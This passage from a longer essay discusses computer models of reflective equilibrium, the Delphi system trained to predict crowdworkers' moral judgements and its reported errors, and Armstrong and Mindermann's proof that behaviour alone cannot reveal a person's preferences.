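In step 1, the theory contradicts the judgement about the footbridge, which adds 1 to the shortfall in account, and implies something about each of the two principles, which adds 0.3 for each. Dividing 1.6 by 7 and squaring gives 0.052, so account is 0.948. The theory has two principles and settles all seven sentences, so systematicity is 1 − (1/7)², or 0.980. Faithfulness is still 1. The ban alone would be simpler, but it would leave the judgement about switching unexplained as well, and its score is only 0.952. By step 3, the commitments fit the theory so well that one unexplained judgement lowers the score less than a second principle would.

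Step 1 involved a tie, however, because the head count plus the judgement against killing one person to save one other also scores 0.970. If the random choice goes that way, the run mirrors the first, and the person ends up accepting the head count and the conclusion that the doctor ought to cut up the patient in Room 306, again with a score of 0.992. The same person, with the same judgements and weights, can thus end with either theory, and nothing in the model favours one result over the other.

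### What the weights decide

Step 4 raised the score by only 0.001. If we move 0.02 of the weight from systematicity to faithfulness, the step doesn't happen, and the person still believes that one ought to switch the track, although the ban doesn't imply it. Beisbart and colleagues checked that their results hold across a region of weights around the ones they chose, but this example is close to the edge of that region.

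Weights can also determine which theory a person accepts. Freivogel considers starting commitments that correspond to the head count, the judgements about switching and the footbridge, and the judgement against killing one person to save one other. When systematicity has a weight of about 0.62, the person ends with the head count alone and no view on killing one to save one. When systematicity has a weight of about 0.13 and faithfulness a weight of 0.44, the person keeps the judgement against killing one to save one as a second principle.

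The published weights also count simplicity so heavily that some odd positions rank highly. A person who keeps all five original judgements, and treats each as a principle because no single principle explains them, scores 0.820. Suppose this person instead denies that it is wrong to kill two people as a means of saving one, rejects both principles because they imply that it is wrong, and gives up every other judgement. This position follows from one principle and scores 0.949. The procedure never reaches it from the five judgements, because better options are available.

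Freivogel proves that, for positive weights, the position with the highest weighted score is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that one can't improve it on one goal without losing on another. Freivogel also argues that every Pareto-efficient position scores highest under some choice of weights, so the weights alone would decide among them. That argument can fail when there are gaps between the possible positions. Suppose three positions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two goals. The third is Pareto efficient, but one of the others scores higher overall whatever the weights. So changing the weights may not select every efficient position, though it can still select very different ones.

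In computer models of reflective equilibrium, the weights on account and systematicity set the trade-off between fit and simplicity. A person who trusts their judgements about cases will want to give account more weight. For Hanson and Beckstead, the assumed reliability of intuitions likewise sets this trade-off. Solomonoff induction has no such weights, because one bit of program length always trades against one bit of log loss.

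### Why the procedure stops, and where

The procedure always stops. After the first step, every change raises the score, because the rules keep the current theory or commitments unless an alternative scores higher. A person can accept, reject or leave open each of seven sentences, which allows 3⁷, or 2,187, sets of commitments. The number of theories is also finite, so the score can't rise forever.

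But the process can stop below the highest possible score, because each step changes either the theory or the commitments, and sometimes only changing both at once would raise the score. A hiker who can walk only north–south or east–west can get stuck in the same way on a ridge that runs diagonally. Even the highest-scoring position may have a theory that doesn't fit the commitments, since simplicity or faithfulness can make up for poor account. Beisbart and colleagues reserve the term *full* reflective equilibrium for a position that has the highest score and whose theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

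They ran the procedure from 500 random sets of starting commitments. It reached the highest possible score in 95 per cent of cases, and 75 per cent of those end points were full equilibria. When they instead used the four sets of commitments from their worked examples and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

Freivogel tested the model much more widely, using 10 random patterns of implication, 100 sets of starting commitments for each and 276 combinations of weights. Following every branch after a tie produced 674,297 end points, of which only 11.5 per cent were full equilibria. When account had more weight than faithfulness, an average of 74 per cent of the end points with the highest possible score were full equilibria, compared with 13 per cent when it didn't. The good results from 2021 are therefore partly due to the weights that Beisbart and colleagues chose,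 which favour account over faithfulness by more than three to one.

Even a full equilibrium can be a monstrous moral view. Someone who begins with either the head count or the ban, and exactly what follows from it, scores a perfect 1 on all three goals and never changes their mind. The scores depend only on which sentences imply which, so they stay the same if we replace "ought" with "ought not" throughout.

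### Ten reasoners in separate armchairs

Defenders of the method sometimes hope that people who follow it will come to agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) tested this in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* with a different model, in which simulated reasoners consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. A case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as YYYN. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance. For example, a rule with YYYY at its centre and a tolerance of 0.25 covers every case that differs from YYYY in at most one of its four answers.

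Some cases come with an intuition that one should accept or reject them. A reasoner whose rule and intuition agree, or who has no intuition about the case, follows the rule. When the rule and intuition conflict, the reasoner can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. The central case can often move in more than one way. If the rule is YYYN with a tolerance of 0.25 and the case NYYY seems acceptable, moving the central case to either NYYN or YYYY would make the rule accept it. Reasoners never revisit a case once they have judged it, and they drop the intuition about a postponed case when they return to it, so everyone eventually has a rule that fits all their verdicts.

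In each simulation, ten reasoners worked alone. When they started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule reduced the divergence but didn't eliminate it. They diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions, because each conflict between rule and intuition was another chance to choose differently. Agreeing on which features of a case mattered most had only a small effect. Reasoners who usually changed their tolerance stayed closer together than those who usually moved the central case, mainly because they had fewer options. Some of those who changed their tolerance became so strict that they accepted no cases.

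The groups did well when all ten reasoners started with the same rule, had the same habits for resolving conflicts, ranked features the same way, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases, and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to meet these conditions. They also tried giving the intuitions a hidden pattern, so that a case had to have a certain feature to seem acceptable. This helped only when the reasoners had intuitions about at most roughly a tenth of the cases.

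Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favour the method, so real communities should find agreement even harder. This is convincing about whether each person reaches an equilibrium, since the model guarantees it, but less convincing about whether people reach the same one. Real people can reconsider an early verdict, while the model's reasoners must build all their later rules around it, so the effects of early accidents are permanent.

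### Getting closer without meeting

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the 2021 model to separate three complaints that critics often treat as one. The first, that the method doesn't produce a unique result, is often true. One person with fixed starting commitments fairly commonly reaches a single end point, but people with different starting commitments seldom reach the same one. The second is that the method doesn't bring people closer together. In the simulations it did, since random pairs of people held incompatible positions much less often at the end than at the start. The third is that the method can justify anything. Freivogel replies that far fewer positions are equilibria than are possible starting points, and concludes that several positions can be justified, but not every position.

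These results answer the critics who say the method does nothing. They are weaker evidence that the positions people end with are correct. People who give up judgements that a few simple principles can't explain will tend to disagree less, whichever principles are right. And ruling out most positions doesn't settle a dispute between two that remain, such as the head count and the ban.

Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, introduce a collection of twelve papers on the method, several of which look for other routes to agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter contribute a new model in which reasoners share their verdicts, and each verdict serves as a precedent for the other reasoners. The more of them were in contact, the more likely they were to adopt the same principle. This is a plausible account of how real communities come to agree, but agreement reached by following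 precedents is poor evidence that the first verdicts were right.

Folke Tersman argues that people shouldn't start from judgements that their equals dispute. Removing these judgements makes people less likely to end up with radically different views but, as Tersman acknowledges, leaves fewer judgements for choosing between theories. In the dispute between the head count and the ban, his proposal would remove the judgements about the footbridge, and perhaps most of the others.

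Richard Lohse adapted the 2021 model to study whether citizens with different moral outlooks could each come to accept the same conception of justice, a question from Rawls's later work. Lohse's simulated citizens adjusted their views a little at a time, and they were more likely to agree when more of the outlooks implied that conception. In this model, the moral outlooks already contain the premises that lead to agreement.

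Two other papers in the collection bring in observations. Manuel Cordes points out that a principle yields a verdict on a case only when combined with factual beliefs, so a change in the facts can force a change in principles. Cordes's example is the British rule against trying someone twice for the same offence, which lost support after DNA testing brought it into conflict with people's convictions. The discovery of DNA testing was an observation, but it counted against the rule only because people already had convictions about what should happen when new evidence appears.

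Akira Inoue and colleagues gave members of the public thought experiments about distributing resources. They compared theories using the Akaike information criterion, a statistical score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. A refined version of *sufficientarianism*, the view that what matters is that everyone has enough, did no better than *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. The method is close to Hanson's curve-fitting, and the criterion likewise estimates only how well a theory would predict more of the public's reactions.

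### The most probable complete theory

In *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén proposes a version of the method that is more directly connected to probability. In this version, a person's judgements are their *credences*, or degrees of belief in claims, from 0 to 1. Theories are claims that the person *accepts*, which means adopting a policy of using them as premises. A person can accept a claim without being confident that it is true.

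Dellsén first rejects the simplest link between credence and acceptance, on which people accept whatever they find probable enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and someone gives each of two independent claims a credence of 0.8. They would accept each claim but not the conjunction, whose probability is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. But anyone who uses both claims as premises is already relying on them together.

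Dellsén instead compares *comprehensive* theories, each of which answers every question that a person has about a topic. In reflective equilibrium, the person's credences obey the laws of probability, and they accept only what follows from the comprehensive theory that they find more probable than any other. Suppose someone gives credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three such theories, and only the first implies that one ought to push the man off the footbridge. They accept the first theory, and therefore that one ought to push the man, although their credence in each is only 0.40. Everything they accept follows from a single consistent theory, so they can't accept contradictory claims. Dellsén thinks this is a good description of what philosophers do when they accept a theory's implausible implication because the theory is better overall.

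The result depends on the credences, and Dellsén lets these start at "any values whatsoever", as long as they end up coherent. Dellsén doesn't describe how a person should make them coherent. Someone else who gives the first theory a credence of 0.35 and the second 0.40 accepts the second theory and is just as fully in equilibrium.

These two people could come to agree if they shared an assumption about how reliable intuitions are, or used the same reference machine, but they would not get either from anything they observe. The probabilistic version therefore specifies exactly what to accept given one's credences, but leaves open which credences to have.

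### Can the method survive its starting points?

The main objection to reflective equilibrium is that its output depends on where people start. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that it seemed to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". In the computer models, the output also depends on the weights. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), Beisbart and Brun collect the objections to the method and try to answer them all with a single version of it.

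Their first reply is that critics expect too much. Justification doesn't guarantee truth, and two people with different evidence can be justified in believing incompatible things. No method can turn arbitrary input into sensible results. They also think the method aims at understanding a subject through a theory, which can require trading accuracy against other virtues. This is a reasonable defence of reflective equilibrium as an account of when a person is justified. But it allows that supporters of the head count and supporters of the ban can both be justified, and the method then doesn't determine which side is right.

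The second reply is that the method changes people's views more than critics suppose. The example given is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a roulette wheel is more likely to land on black after a run of reds. Someone might hold this belief along with a principle that supports it, and the two would be consistent. In wide reflective equilibrium, the belief also has to fit probability theory, and many people have given it up because it doesn't. Probability theory can correct the belief because its support doesn't come from the gambler's own opinions. Anyone can count what the wheel does after five reds, but nobody has a comparable check on a moral intuition.

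Beisbart and Brun's third reply concerns the starting commitments. They agree that coherence alone can't create justification, and require that some of a person's final commitments have *independent credibility*, some claim to belief apart from their fit with the rest. They add that people can tell reasonably well which commitments have it, and that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume this. In ethics, this is the normative assumption that Hanson and Beckstead express as a number. A person whose monstrous commitments fit together perfectly can make the same assumption, though it may be a sensible one. Beisbart and Brun leave it to separate theories of intuition, perception and memory to determine which commitments are credible. For moral intuitions, this raises Cummins's problem of calibration again.

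On weights, Beisbart and Brun reply that people who have different goals, or who trade off the same goals differently, should expect to prefer different theories. They compare this to the dispute over how to interpret quantum mechanics, in which each rival does better by some standards and worse by others. The comparison partly supports them, since physicists do have to weigh simplicity against other virtues without a formula. But one of the rivals they mention, the GRW theory, predicts faint effects that standard quantum mechanics doesn't, so experiments can count for or against it, whereas no experiment can count for or against the head count or the ban.

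Beisbart and colleagues considered in 2021 how to choose the weights. One option is to let the person using the method choose them, which they admit could make its advice seem quite arbitrary. The weights could also vary with the topic, or be set to make the model's results as plausible as possible and as close as possible to what supporters of the method expect. For abstract sentences, a plausible result is one that removes contradictions and keeps most of the starting commitments. For moral sentences, someone has to judge whether it is plausible that the doctor ought to cut up the patient in Room 306, and the weights will reflect that judgement.

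## Delphi, a system trained to predict moral judgements

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a system that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained to predict moral judgements. They gathered a very large number of real judgements to train it, whereas computer models of reflective equilibrium start from judgements that their designers made up. A user types a short description of an act, and Delphi returns a verdict. For "helping a friend" it returns "it's good", and for "helping a friend spread fake news" it returns "it's bad".

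Delphi seems to supply what is missing according to step 3 of the argument. People's moral judgements are events, and so "observations" in Harman's second sense, which means researchers can record and predict them and score the predictions. One might hope that a predictor with a high enough score has learned what is right.

### Where the verdicts came from

The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, combine four existing collections of judgements by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Most come from Social Chemistry, for which crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations from sources such as the advice column Dear Abby and the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". For example, one rule is that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. ETHICS has short scenarios labelled by whether the behaviour is acceptable, and it leaves out divisive subjects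 such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For Moral Stories, crowdworkers received a norm and wrote one action that follows it and one that breaks it. The fourth collection contains social media posts labelled as offensive or not.

The Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples come from far fewer separate human decisions. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, which software turned into about 972,000 examples by rewording them as descriptions and questions, with and without background. Software also made 478,000 statements for Delphi to accept or reject, many by reversing a rule. For example, it changed "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" to "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", and the correct response was to disagree.

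A later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes the people who labelled the data as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Many of their judgements are not obviously moral. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) points out that Delphi's "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is health advice. Jiang and colleagues cite work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. This is a reasonable defence of including judgements about rudeness, but it doesn't apply to advice about allergies.

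Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, which some of the same researchers had already trained on common-sense questions. Training on the Norm Bank then adjusted those parameters to make the crowdworkers' answers more probable. As Talat and colleagues explain, such training minimises log loss, the measure of fit that Solomonoff induction also uses, so Delphi is a predictor in the sense relevant to the normativity gap.

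### What 92.8 per cent measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was correct on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen. They compared it with GPT-3, then the best-known language model, with and without sample answers to imitate. All the figures in the table are percentages.

| What counts as correct | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 samples | GPT-3 with none | Always giving the commonest label |
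|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the label good, neutral or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Matching the label bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Matching the label agree or disagree | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 50.0 |
| Raters accept the wording of a verdict | 91.2 | 83.9 | – | – |
| Raters accept the wording of a yes/no answer | 94.3 | 81.6 | – | – |

Delphi's headline figure equals the average of its last two rows, in which three further crowdworkers rated each answer and the majority decided. GPT-3's figure without samples, 60.2 per cent, equals the average of 52.3 and 68.1, the percentages of its answers that matched the labels. So the two headline figures don't measure quite the same thing, though Delphi leads in every row. In the journal version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reach 79.4 and 79.5 per cent without samples.

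Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on the labellers' habits. A smaller version reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the data, about 1,400 examples, against 93.2 per cent with all of it. The language model evidently had most of what it needed before it was trained on the Norm Bank.

The accuracy of newer general-purpose models varies widely between benchmarks. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5, on three of Delphi's source datasets. All six scored 100 per cent on Moral Stories. On ETHICS they ranged from 67 to 84 per cent and averaged 78.5, while Delphi had scored 81 on that benchmark's everyday scenarios after 100 extra training examples. They averaged 31 per cent on Social Chemistry, but the task there, choosing among five categories from a psychological theory of morality, differed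 from Delphi's. If far more capable models do no better than Delphi on ETHICS, part of the remaining error probably comes from the particular labels, which a model can learn only from the labellers.

Models predict the average opinion of a large group very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 estimated how appropriate Americans consider various everyday behaviours. Their estimates accounted for 89 and 91 per cent of the variation in the average ratings and were more accurate than those of nearly every individual person, but the models' errors were systematic.

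Delphi made some serious mistakes. It rated torturing a cat in secret as "cruel", but torturing one "if others don't see it" as "okay". It also rated genocide "if it creates jobs" as "okay". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Hardly any crowdworker would agree that the torture or the genocide was okay, so those verdicts are prediction errors that a better predictor would not make.

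### A perfect predictor in a prejudiced town

Some errors would remain even if prediction were perfect. Talat and colleagues observe that prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and that in some areas the majority shares it. Suppose that in one town, nine people in ten think a landlord may refuse to rent a flat to a Roma family. Predictor A gives a probability of 0.9 to a resident answering "that's acceptable" and 0.1 to "that's wrong". Predictor B reverses the two probabilities. Ten residents answer, and nine say it is acceptable.

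Predictor A gave these answers a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, and B gave them 0.1⁹ × 0.9, a ratio of 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1, in A's favour. Nobody who knows only that a person lives in the town could predict their answer better than A does. If A has to give a single verdict, it will be that the refusal is acceptable. Anyone who thinks the refusal is wrong will conclude that A repeats the town's error, and that any change that corrected this would lower A's score.

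The 43 million to 1 ratio compares two hypotheses about the residents. It doesn't affect the odds that the refusal is wrong rather than permissible, because the residents' upbringing makes their answers equally probable either way. Step 3 still holds.

Jiang and colleagues expected Delphi to inherit prejudices that the crowdworkers shared, and tested for them. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, most often those about poor and homeless people and people from places such as North Korea. When the wording was changed to "should have the right", it rejected 0.2 per cent. The researchers then had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from its public website and retrained it, which reduced the figures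 to 0.7 and 0.1 per cent.

The test counts every rejection as a bias, whatever the crowdworkers think. This standard is a normative assumption, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge as a choice. They note that the Declaration forbids slavery and so excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. Few people would object to this assumption, but it could not have been derived from accurate predictions, however accurate they were.

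The journal version adds explicit rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The combined system splits a query into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole, the parts and some paraphrases. It then adds the rules' verdicts and searches for the weighted selection of verdicts with the fewest contradictions. It gives a negative verdict on "mass genocide for greater good". The rules raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on difficult queries from the website and lowered it by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank. Both figures measure agreement with crowdworkers, so a rule lowers the score when it corrects a mistake that the crowdworkers share.

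### Describing a judgement and issuing one

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as *descriptive* ethics, the study of what people believe about morality. Talat and colleagues reply that a system built to produce moral verdicts is normative whatever its makers intend, because a verdict ranks some acts above others. Delphi would answer a question about the landlord with "it's okay" rather than "most of the people we asked think it's okay", and the second statement can be true when the first is false.

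Some critics of Delphi also object to averaging moral judgements. When a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, the average came very close, but anyone can check an ox's weight on a scale. The critics consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. They argue that conflicting judgements are useful for describing a population, but that a normative system built from them would contradict itself and leave no room for the debate through which societies came to reject slavery.

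The reply appears in a revision of the Delphi paper whose authors include the philosopher Regina Rini. Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported the prevailing moral views of many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. Saying that people ought to follow those views would take further arguments, which they don't offer. They say Delphi's judgements can conflict because only a finished moral theory has to be consistent. Scientists begin with reports that disagree and correct them through better sampling or theory. Moral philosophers likewise start from intuitions they know to be inconsistent, and can use reflective equilibrium to reconcile them.

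Talat and colleagues' general claim seems too strong, because a historian can write out the verdict that a seventeenth-century court would have given on a supposed witch without endorsing it. But the historian tells readers whose verdict it is, and a survey reports what share of people gave each answer. Delphi's output does neither. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council, its website gained a disclaimer only after users had drawn racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements from the system. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues concede much of the criticism, saying that Delphi predicts the judgements of US participants and is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

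The reply about conflicting judgements is correct, but it defends moral philosophy better than Delphi. In reflective equilibrium, one stubborn judgement can overturn a principle. In Delphi's training, an uncommon judgement slightly lowers the probability of the common one, which still becomes the verdict. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi doesn't reconcile judgements in the way these theories require. They suggest that a moral realist might nevertheless trust the average, as one trusts the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. But guesses about marbles either have no shared bias or have one that counting the marbles would reveal, whereas the people in the prejudiced town share a bias that can't be checked by counting.

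### What better prediction could add

Delphi's verdicts do not distinguish judgements that people would keep after any amount of thought from those they would drop within a minute. A better predictor could separate the two. Researchers could record what people think of a case at first, then again after they have heard objections, learned more facts or seen the cases in another order, and train a model to predict both answers. These are ordinary observations, and the results could be unwelcome. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, for example, found that asking philosophers to reflect did not reduce the effect that the order of the cases had on their judgements.

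Suppose such a predictor forecasts that the share of the town who accept the landlord's refusal would fall from 90 to 40 per cent after a week of discussion with Roma families, while the share who condemn killing a stranger for fun would stay at 99 per cent. That would be a reason to choose the second judgement over the first as a reliable starting point for reflective equilibrium. The forecasts could also show which disputes would end if both sides had the same information. Jiang and colleagues took a small step in this direction by scoring difficult queries separately according to whether all five annotators agreed.

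Prediction could also reveal which features of a case affect people's judgements. Delphi answers "it's okay" to "killing a bear to save a child" and "it's wrong" to "killing a bear to please a child". On 259 situations written to test such changes, it was right 88.7 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for GPT-3 at its best. An accurate model could compare millions of variants, more than any psychologist could put to volunteers, and identify features that sway people although nobody would defend them. This would help with Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect judgements about cases and find the principles behind them. Delphi consists of 11 billion numbers, with no stated principles, but its predictions could supply cases on which to test proposed principles. The predictions would add no independent evidence, since they derive from the same crowdworkers' judgements.

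To treat stability as a sign of truth, we have to assume that reflection improves judgement and decide what counts as reflection. The town might become less prejudiced after a week with Roma families and more prejudiced after a week of a nationalist party's meetings. A good enough predictor could forecast both results, but we could not tell from the forecasts which week had improved the town's judgement and which had made it worse.

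## Inferring a person's values from behaviour

Delphi learned from what people call right and wrong, whereas economists have long preferred to look at what people do. Under their principle of *revealed preference*, someone who keeps buying tea when coffee costs the same presumably prefers tea. Computer scientists have their own version, *inverse reinforcement learning*, which reverses the ordinary reinforcement learning problem of finding actions that earn a given reward. It infers from a person's actions what reward they were pursuing. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

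Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't show what is good for a person, even by that person's own standards. The method therefore doesn't work for values in general.

### A reward, a planner and one drink

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. The *reward function* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person values it. The *planner* turns a reward function into a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner accounts for all of the person's rationality and irrationality. One planner picks the best action for any reward function, while another might favour whatever is pleasant now over what matters later.

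The observer knows the whole policy from the start, including what the person would do in situations that will never arise, so a failure can't be due to too little data. The observer only has to split the policy back into its two parts, a planner and a reward function. A pair fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that every possible reward function belongs to some pair of planner and reward function that fits the observed policy. The proof pairs any given reward function with a planner that ignores reward functions and always produces that policy. By the same theorem, every planner capable of producing the policy also belongs to a pair that fits, since being capable of it just means that some reward function leads the planner to it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it is, but the result means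 that behaviour alone doesn't rule out anything a person might want.

Suppose someone always stops after one drink. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | How to give them what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational person who wants to stop | 1 for stopping, 0 for another drink | Picks the highest reward | Put the bottle away |
| A perfectly irrational person who wants to go on | −1 for stopping, 0 for another drink | Picks the lowest reward | Pour another |
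| A person with no preferences | 0 for everything | Stops after one drink, whatever the reward | Do either |

Even if we consider only these three reward functions, the drinker's behaviour reveals little about what they want. A planner specifies, for each reward function, whether the person stops or goes on, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible planners and 24 pairs of planner and reward function. Seeing the person stop rules out 12 pairs and leaves four for each reward function. Someone who began by thinking all 24 pairs equally likely would therefore still think the three reward functions equally likely.

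An observer who starts with an opinion about the planner does better. Suppose they think the drinker is nine times as likely to pick the best option as the worst. If the drinker stops, the observer will then think it nine times as likely that the drinker wants to stop as that they want to go on. An observer with the opposite opinion about the planner will draw the opposite conclusion. Similarly, when Hanson and Beckstead treated moral intuitions as measurements, the conclusions depended on how reliable one assumed the intuitions to be.

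Earlier researchers knew of a milder ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, changes no choices, but this is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. A rational person might also stop after one drink because they dislike a second or because they are driving home. We can find out which by watching them on an evening when they walk, because we assume they are rational on both evenings. Without that assumption, Theorem 1 applies to both evenings together.

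### What the wrong guess can cost

A host who wants to please the drinker still has to decide whether to pour, without knowing what the drinker wants. Suppose that doing what the drinker wants is worth 1 to the drinker and doing the opposite is worth −1. If the drinker wanted to stop, a host who always pours loses 2 compared with the best choice. A host who tosses a coin loses 1 on average, whatever the drinker wanted. No way of deciding can guarantee an average loss of less than 1, which is half the worst possible loss.

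Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. An agent's *regret* is the difference between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. Whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible in that environment. This can be shown with the reward function that has the widest gap between the best and worst ways of behaving, and the negative of that function. The best behaviour under one is the worst under the other, so an agent's regrets under the two add up to the whole gap, and at least one must be half of it or more.

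This is a bound on the worst case and doesn't show how likely that case is. A host with good reason to think that guests generally know what they want can ignore the bound. But Theorem 1 implies that this reason can't have come only from watching guests.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Mathematicians call results of this type *no-free-lunch theorems*, and the usual way around them is to favour simple explanations. If every continuation of a string of digits is equally likely, nobody can predict the next digit, but Solomonoff's preference for short programs makes prediction possible again. Armstrong and Mindermann use an argument about compression to claim that this preference doesn't penalise the explanation that a person unfailingly chooses what they like least, because explanations of this kind are among the shortest, even though they seem contrived.

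1. Take the shortest program that describes any pair that fits. Suppose it is 1,000,000 bits long.
2. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so a few more bits turn this program into a program for the policy.
3. A few more bits turn a program for the policy into any of three pairs. One combines no preferences with a planner that always produces the policy. Another combines a planner that picks the highest reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The last reverses the signs of both parts of that pair.
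4. If steps 2 and 3 add at most 100 bits, each of the three pairs is at most 1,000,100 bits long, and no pair that fits is shorter than 1,000,000 bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*, including the one with the rational planner. That pair happens to give a sensible answer about the drinker, but it treats no action as a mistake. If someone misreads a timetable and misses a train, the pair implies that they wanted to miss it.

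An acceptable pair has to separate wants from mistakes, and this seems to take extra information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable pair would have to specify how much of each offer for chocolate came from the number and how much from a liking for chocolate. If specifying all such biases took another 10,000 bits, Solomonoff's weights would favour each degenerate pair by at least 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ to 1.

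This part of the argument is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality are complicated and variable. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Nobody has found a simple rule for inferring people's preferences from their actions, despite thousands of years of trying.

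The evidence is weaker than it looks, because it shows that a reasonable pair of planner and reward function would be complicated, but the policy is complicated too. If brains contain something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might describe those two parts, just as the shortest description of the planets' movements may consist of some laws and starting positions. The degenerate pairs would then have to include the real reward function and planner inside their copy of the policy, and would be slightly longer than the real pair, a possibility the compression argument doesn't rule out.

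Even so, the objection helps little with the drinker, because of a simpler result in the same paper. If a pair fits, reversing the signs of both its reward function and its planner gives a new pair that produces exactly the same actions, and its length differs only by the few bits needed for the reversal. Similarly, if we called every positive charge negative and every negative charge positive, all the predictions of physics would stay the same. Physicists would say that only the labels had changed, but a host can't treat "wants to stop" and "wants to go on" as two labels for one theory.

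Perhaps the reversal adds 5 bits, so the simpler pair is still favoured 32 to 1. But as with the two theories of welfare, changing the programming language can reverse these odds. If the language has a built-in instruction for finding the lowest score but none for the highest, the planner that picks what the person likes least may be shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the choice of language. It would be false in a language designed so that the reasonable pair is written "0" and all the others are enormously long. They therefore limit it to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like those above, and the reversal of signs, add no more than some small number of bits. They leave how small the number must be to intuition. The requirement is mild, since finding the highest of several numbers takes only a short loop in most programming languages. But further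 evidence cannot outweigh the choice of language here, because the observer already has all the evidence there could be.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Penalising explanations that take a long time to run might count against a reward function built from the policy, because the planner has to run the policy once for each available action. But the explanation with no preferences runs the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow an explanation in which the person has no preferences in half of all situations and is perfectly rational in the other half.

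### Is this Hume's problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's gap between is and ought, with behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought". They argue that an observer needs normative assumptions to cross the gap, in this case ones that favour some pairs over others that fit equally well. Any two pairs that fit give the same probability to any given observation of behaviour, so step 3 of the numbered argument is a theorem in this case rather than a premise.

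The comparison with Hume is looser than this suggests, because what the drinker wants seems to be a fact about the drinker, and people can want a drink that they ought not to have. To get from the drinker's behaviour to what someone ought to do for them, we must infer what the drinker wants from their actions, and then what is right from what they want. Theorem 1 concerns only the first inference. Inferring the temperature from a thermometer reading also requires an assumption about the thermometer, but that doesn't make temperature a normative matter.

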